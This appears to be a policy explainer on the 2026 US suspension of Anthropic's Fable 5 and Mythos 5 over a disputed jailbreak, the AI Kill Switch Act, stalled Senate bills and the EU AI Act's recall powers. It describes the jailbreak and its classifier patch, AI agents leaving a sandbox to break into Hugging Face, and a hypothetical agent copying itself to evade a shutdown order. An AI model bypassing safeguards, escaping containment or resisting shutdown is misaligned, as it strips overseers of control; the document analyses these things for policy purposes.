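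Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, and later to about 40 more, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. In late April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations. The White House objected, citing security and a possible shortage of compute, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports. Anthropic replied, "Compute is not a constraint," in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

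The White House had objected but had not issued an order, and the two sides kept talking. Officials later approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened export controls over a case like this. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company cut off a global telecommunications firm without being threatened. Either way, officials trusted Anthropic less, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

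### From a phone call to a shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

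The two sides disagree about what happened the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. without having raised any such concern before, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the threat only as a national security threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

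### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

An export control limits what people may send abroad, often by requiring a license. American controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a license, without the public consultation a new rule usually needs. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

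Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. The restriction did not cover Americans or lawful permanent residents, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell who its users were. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the only safe way to comply was to cut off access for everyone.

The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that controls on staff access could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

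### The disputed jailbreak

Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* in the Miami Herald. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

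Officials argued their case more fully in the press. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, which may have been a second reason for the order.

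Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, agreed that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask.

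On June 30, after more testing, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw. But every other model the company tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

That comparison is good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything dangerous, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have used a similar trick to get more. Anthropic's best answer was that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company admitted that someone would probably find one eventually.

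Officials had only a day to weigh all this, and Anthropic arguably should have cooperated even if their evidence was poor. Mowshowitz concluded in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down when asked. A voluntary pause of a few days would have harmed the company much less than the order did.

### The way back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. More than 80 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The government then restored access in two steps:

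| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | A small number of Glasswing partners | The public |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies | No customers |
| July 1 | US partners, with wider access under discussion | The public |

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first because the government could approve its users individually. Lutnick also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again, but reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

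To bring Fable back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and compute for government testing. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale has four criteria:

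- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find out about it.

With a scale like this on June 12, the two sides could have argued about how Amazon's finding scored on the first criterion instead of whether a jailbreak existed. If Anthropic's tests were right, the finding would have scored low.

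During the talks, officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. They settled for a set of promises and a patch against one bypass technique. So either the danger was smaller than they had feared, or in July they accepted a risk they had refused in June.

### OpenAI agrees to wait

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but let only a small group of customers use them. The administration had asked it to stagger the release because the strongest version, Sol, was very good at finding security flaws. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* how OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which responded with feedback. After further government testing, OpenAI released the models to everyone on July 9.

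OpenAI called the delay voluntary and said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". But its rival Anthropic had just had its best models taken offline overnight. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios after the Anthropic order.

It is unclear whether the government thought it was giving permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that "No such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

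The delay affected only customers, and OpenAI kept testing its models internally. Sol was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in, which began two days after the public release.

### Executive Order 14,409

President Trump signed an order on AI security on June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

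The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

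Trump did not want a licensing system. The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and section 3(c) specifies that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The White House official who spoke to Axios went further, saying the order barred such requirements. But section 3(c) does not forbid them, and section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Lutnick could therefore use export-control law without contradicting the order's text, although the result looked a lot like the licensing that Trump had declined to create.

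Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. It is hard to see how the company could have broken it, because participation was to be voluntary and agencies had until August 1 to design the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

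### Did the law allow it?

Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible legal basis, depending on what it was controlling. Export law fits a model's weights best, but Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But to ban all foreign use on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

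The Commerce Department had taken a narrower view of its powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

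The government could reply that AI is different because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access might then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports leave out finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, work backward from a finished program to its source code.

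Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown thought the public record gave some support to the fear of foreign military use, but called a worldwide restriction on those grounds unprecedented.

### Speed without rules

The Commerce Department got both models taken offline a day after Jassy's call, before anyone had reported any harm. That was faster than even the FAA's grounding of the MD-11s. Anyone could check compliance by seeing whether Fable still answered. The order would have been far less effective if Anthropic had published the weights, and it did not stop the company from training a stronger model.

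The rest of the process was much weaker. Lutnick set no standard for how dangerous a jailbreak had to be, and the restriction applied "until further notice", with no conditions for ending it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked who would decide when access could resume and by what criteria. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

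There was also no clear way to appeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* (2026) sets out a general procedure for challenging the bureau's actions under the export regulations, but it is uncertain whether it covered this letter, and an appeal inside the department would have meant asking an official to overrule the secretary. The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter lifting them did not define when the government could reimpose them or guarantee a hearing if it did.

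Supporters of broad discretion argue that an emergency leaves no time for hearings. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Loveless sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later, since nobody can take back what a foreign military has already learned. Officials may also have intelligence that they can't publish without exposing a source.

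These are good reasons to act quickly and keep some evidence secret, but they don't explain why the government needed to keep its standard secret too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that one-off private orders leave the industry and the public unable to tell what the threat is. Other developers could not learn from Anthropic's case what they had to fix. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish technical thresholds that apply to every company, which would not require a new law.

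Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a grudge. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Officials said the two disputes were unrelated, and they may have been. But when the government had to show a court its reasons for the earlier action, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) said, "The record is slim." In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, so a company can't count on judges to reject the government's reasons.

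Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless" and argued that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. Congress could, for example, let officials halt a model immediately but make the order expire within days unless they justified it to a court, in a closed hearing if necessary. Under that rule, the government could still have acted on June 12 but would have had to defend its evidence well before the end of the month. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create emergency powers of this kind.

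## The AI Kill Switch Act and the bills blocked in the US Senate

On July 23, 2026, three weeks after the government lifted its controls on Fable, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. They were Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The bill would let officials stop an AI system without relying on a law meant for exports. It was still in committee in late November. By then, two senators had tried to pass AI safety bills through a faster procedure that any single senator can block, and a colleague had blocked every attempt.

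### Which companies the act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of compute at American cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

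The revenue test in Lieu's bill could leave out newly released models. SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, but Lieu's bill counts only revenue "from such technology". If "such technology" means a single model, a new model would have earned nothing the year before, and the act would not apply in the months when people understand the model's dangers least. Counting revenue from all of a company's large models together would avoid this. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle the question, because it would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

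### What would count as an emergency

The secretary of homeland security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- behavior that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
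- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

Only the second kind requires any harm, so DHS could act before anyone was hurt. But it would have to wait for a model to misbehave. A test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon would not be enough, because a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.)

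That exception makes it doubtful that the act would have covered the events its sponsors cite. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the June order against Anthropic. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. DHS could argue that the agents left the test when they left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

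The June case fits even less well. Amazon's researchers had found a way for people to get around Fable's safeguards, and nobody had claimed that the model resisted shutdown or pursued its own goals. Officials who wanted to stop Fable might still have needed export-control law.

### From an incident to an order

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs, and the agent runs on a covered model that a developer provides over the internet. An engineer tells the agent to shut down. Instead, it copies its program to another server and keeps working. That is interference with a shutdown instruction, even if the lights stay on. An order would then come about as follows:

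1. The developer reports the incident to DHS within 15 days of learning about it.
2. DHS investigates through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and can subpoena documents and testimony. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom has a veto, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
3. The secretary orders a response in proportion to the danger. If only one customer's agent is misbehaving, the developer might have to suspend that account. If the same thing is happening at many companies, it might have to stop the model altogether.
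4. The developer carries out the order, preserves the weights and activity records, warns users where practicable, and confirms to DHS that it has complied.
5. DHS checks this with an audit, an on-site inspection or other evidence, and reports the incident and the order to Congress.
6. The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The developer also has 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

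In its rules for companies, DHS would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down, giving it less compute, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version.

Fifteen days is far too long for the first step. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and copied its data within three days. Lieu's bill has no equivalent of SB 53's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, although DHS could act sooner if it heard about an incident some other way.

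The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. A court could overturn an order but would have no deadline for ruling. Otherwise, the process is much better than the one Anthropic faced in June.

The act mainly gives DHS the power to halt the operation of AI systems. The orders it lists concern inference and users' access, and the act applies only to companies that offer their technology to others. The list is not exhaustive, so DHS might try to stop a training run, but the developer would have a good argument that Congress had not authorized it.

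### The duty to build a switch

DHS would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend accounts and shut a system down. It could issue emergency orders without waiting for those rules, so at first it might order a shutdown that a company had not prepared for. OpenAI needed nine days in July to stop every version of one model on its own systems.

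The bill does not explicitly require companies to rehearse a shutdown, although preparation would help. It also excuses a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency could try to use that excuse.

A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days, while one with $50 billion would take in enough to cover each day's penalty in about three and a half hours. A lawsuit is the more serious threat to the largest developers, because DHS could ask the attorney general to sue and a judge could then order them to comply.

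The public would learn little from the incident reports. The bill exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information laws and, unlike SB 53, does not require an annual public summary.

### Failure, abuse and side effects

In *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, legal writer Kit Yona raises the concern that an order might come too late to stop an escaped system. This concern is justified if the system has copied its weights to computers its developer does not control. But in July the research model ran only on OpenAI's own systems, so stopping inference there would have stopped every agent that used it. A switch is most useful before a model escapes, which is a reason to build it early.

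A developer's kill switch cannot stop copies of a model that other people run from published weights. In Britain, a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill deals with shutting down data centers instead. This power could work even if a developer refused to cooperate or had published its weights. But it would also cut off the data center's other customers, perhaps including banks and hospitals, and Britain could not use it on computers abroad.

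Others worry more about who would control the switch. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes the Trump administration's power to decide when to use the switch as a catch. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns in its headline that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". Foreign governments have a related worry because many people outside the United States depend on American models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

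The bill's defenders can reply that the government already stopped two models in June, with fewer limits than the act would impose. Under the act, officials would have to identify an incident, respond in proportion, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company challenged it. These limits are an improvement, but the act defines an incident too loosely to restrain an official with a grudge. AI systems often do things their developers did not intend, and "loss of control" does not require the unintended goal to be dangerous. Congress could fix this by requiring a minimum level of danger.

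Stopping a model could also hurt people who rely on it. To limit that harm, the bill provides for partial measures and backup systems, and it would require DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, when writing its rules. The section on emergency orders does not repeat this duty. It requires only that the response be proportionate to the incident, so an official focused on a misbehaving agent might overlook the hospitals that use the same model.

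Supporters argue that the requirement would help the industry. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that backs the bill, compares such controls to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. Customers may well prefer a system that its maker can stop, which would give companies a strong reason to build some controls without a law. The law matters most for controls that customers won't pay for.

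### How one senator can stop a bill

A bill normally goes first to a committee, which can hold hearings, amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never reach the full chamber. In the Senate, opponents can then prolong debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president.

Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip most of its usual steps. A senator asks for a bill to pass immediately, and it does unless somebody objects, so any one senator can block a bill this way. In April 2026 one senator complained that 99 senators supported a bill and only Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, opposed it, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The same senator had been blocking one of Paul's bills and offered to stop if Paul stopped blocking the other bill.

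On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. Kennedy explained that companies would decide when to use it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). This avoids giving the government a new power it could abuse, but it doesn't help when a company is unwilling to stop or wrong about the danger, as OpenAI's staff were in June.

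Paul objected, arguing that an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software. He asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" He offered instead to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. The next day, Paul called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

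Paul had a point about the procedure, because hearings could have shown which products the bill would affect, and thresholds like those in Lieu's bill would exclude most small medical software companies. Kennedy's impatience was reasonable too. According to Fox News, Congress had added no guardrails to AI development in the three years since Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, met technology executives to plan AI legislation.

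Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried the same shortcut on September 29 with a bill for an AI safety board, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. A day later, Cruz also blocked a bill by fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (Raw Story, 2026).

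Cruz may have opposed Warner's bill partly because he was working on another with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. On September 10, sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that this second bill was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. Stan reported four days later that negotiators wanted AI companies to have a duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. That power could apply before a model is released, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires an incident first.

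But the senators disagreed about how far to go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by September 29, the day Cruz stopped Warner's bill.

Cruz also chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the chamber's technology legislation, so an AI bill that goes through the ordinary process may still have to get past him. That process is slow even for a bill that nobody ends up opposing. For example, S. 71 went to the Commerce Committee in January 2025. The committee approved it 13 months later, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent in May 2026 (Legilist, 2026).

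### After the election

The November elections improved the Kill Switch Act's prospects in the House. Democrats will control the chamber from January 2027, and on November 18 they elected Lieu as chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post there. Lieu wanted to pass the bill sooner, in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. Kennedy had said in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that an AI bill would probably be impossible in that session too. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

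| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Let DHS order a company to slow or stop a model | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | Require a switch that companies control | Paul objected on September 16 |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner | Create an AI safety board | Cruz objected on September 29 |
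| Senate draft | Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Address catastrophic risks | Talks had stalled by September 29 |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Oversee frontier AI and override some state laws | Trahan outlined changes on November 19 |

The dispute over state laws could delay all of these bills. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal law. Trahan's November outline moved toward Lieu's position by keeping state laws that protect people more than federal law does, but the sponsors had not published a new text by late November. In the Senate, a single objection will still block a request for unanimous consent, whichever party is in charge.

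### Do frightening incidents produce laws?

In September, Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). He had already argued against waiting in a speech prepared for July 21, saying his years overseeing the intelligence agencies had taught him that many of the worst national security failures come from recognizing a threat and not acting until after a crisis.

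The Hugging Face break-in gave these bills publicity and a good argument, but it did not cause lawmakers to write them. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, but the copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked. Warner introduced a bill for mandatory government testing of advanced models in a July speech. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described it on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, so he too must have started earlier.

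The lack of a law by December also doesn't show that warnings don't work. Four months is a short time for Congress, especially in an election year, and S. 71 took four times as long just to get through the Senate. The break-in also injured nobody. By contrast, in 1962 Congress passed a drug safety law within months of the American public learning that the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Senator Estes Kefauver had already been pushing for stricter drug laws for years.

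The delay is still discouraging, because the bills had advantages that most don't. Lieu's office cited a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown, and Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never had an industry ask for regulation before. Yet when the Associated Press canvassed Congress in September, members of both parties expected nothing to pass. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) describes divisions within the parties as well as between them. More alarm about AI would not settle whether companies or officials should control the shutdown switch, or whether states may keep their own laws.

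A disaster might force lawmakers to settle those questions in a few weeks. They would probably start from an existing bill, with little time to find its mistakes. They could use hearings now to fix the 15-day reporting deadline and add the missing conditions for a restart, even if they didn't have the votes to pass the bill until later.

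## The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, lets the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026, but had not done so by early December.

### Which models the law covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that people can build into many products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which is the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

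Abilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and it applies regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so notice may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is just as capable.

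### From an accident to a recall

Suppose a Californian company sells Europeans access to a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. An agent running on the model wrecks several electrical transformers at a Spanish utility, and a city loses power for two days.

Even before the accident, Article 55 required the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it from theft. Now the developer must report the accident "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

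The Act doesn't define that in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice does. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. The version published in July 2025 gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. The Californian company might argue that the blackout was reversible because the power came back, and take 15 days to report the ruined transformers as property damage.

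The code also makes signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and stop developing or selling a model that exceeds that limit. But each company sets its own limit. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must also assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risks, and for checking that the arrangement works. Clearer responsibilities might have kept OpenAI from restarting its hacking tests too soon in July.

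Outside experts can report a risk even if the company stays silent. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert the AI Office under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which has to give facts and reasons, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can then decide whether to investigate, and it can also investigate without an alert.

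Article 91 lets the Commission demand the company's safety documents and other information. If this information is inadequate, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can demand access to the model, including the source code. SB 53 does not give California's officials the right to demand such access.

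The Commission can then turn to Article 93. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows it to request that a developer:

- comply with its duties to document the model and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

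The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for finished AI systems. By analogy, withdrawing a model would stop the company from supplying it to anyone new, and recalling it would also disable it for existing customers.

Only the second type of request requires an evaluation first. On a literal reading, the Commission could have the Californian model recalled without testing it, as long as the recall was "necessary and appropriate". But EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court might ask why a milder one would not have been enough, and an evaluation would help the Commission answer.

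The company normally has a right to respond before the Commission acts. The European Union's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) applies a rule from product-safety law that gives a business at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent. In an emergency, the Commission could act immediately and hear the company afterward.

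The AI Office may also negotiate with the company before requesting a measure. If the company promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the case. Anthropic made similar promises to the US government to bring Fable back, but there was no law like this to enforce them. Article 93 sets no conditions for lifting a restriction or recall.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a company that refuses can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to giving misleading answers and refusing access for an evaluation. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, which equals the penalty for 75 days of defiance under Lieu's bill. But Article 101, as adopted in 2024, has no daily penalty for a developer that keeps refusing.

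The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Under the EU's treaties, a company generally has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

| Step | Deadline in the Act |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model above the threshold | Two weeks |
| Report a serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
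| Issue an alert, or act on one | None |
| Answer a request for documents | The Commission sets one each time |
| Give access for an evaluation | The Commission sets one each time |
| Finish the evaluation | None |
| Decide on a restriction, withdrawal, recall or fine | None |

### The stop button is for something else

The Act's best-known rule about stopping AI requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", as Perez quotes it. The rule does not concern general-purpose models. A high-risk system is a finished product with a sensitive purpose, such as ranking job applicants, assessing people for loans or controlling a safety part in a medical device.

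The developer of such a system must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if it breaks the rules. A business that uses one must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. National authorities, not the Commission, supervise most of these systems and can also order a withdrawal or recall. The original text gives the business at most 15 working days to comply.

A hospital that presses its stop button halts only its own software, while the underlying model keeps running for everyone else. Recalling the model would disable every product that depends on it, including those that were working safely.

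The stop-button rule is not yet in force. In July 2026 lawmakers amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), the high-risk rules now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. The amendments did not change the date on which the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models.

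They did give the AI Office more responsibility for finished products. It now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. If a national authority asks the office to act against one of these systems, it has up to four months to say whether it will. That is far too long in an emergency, although the office can answer sooner.

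### What the Commission has done so far

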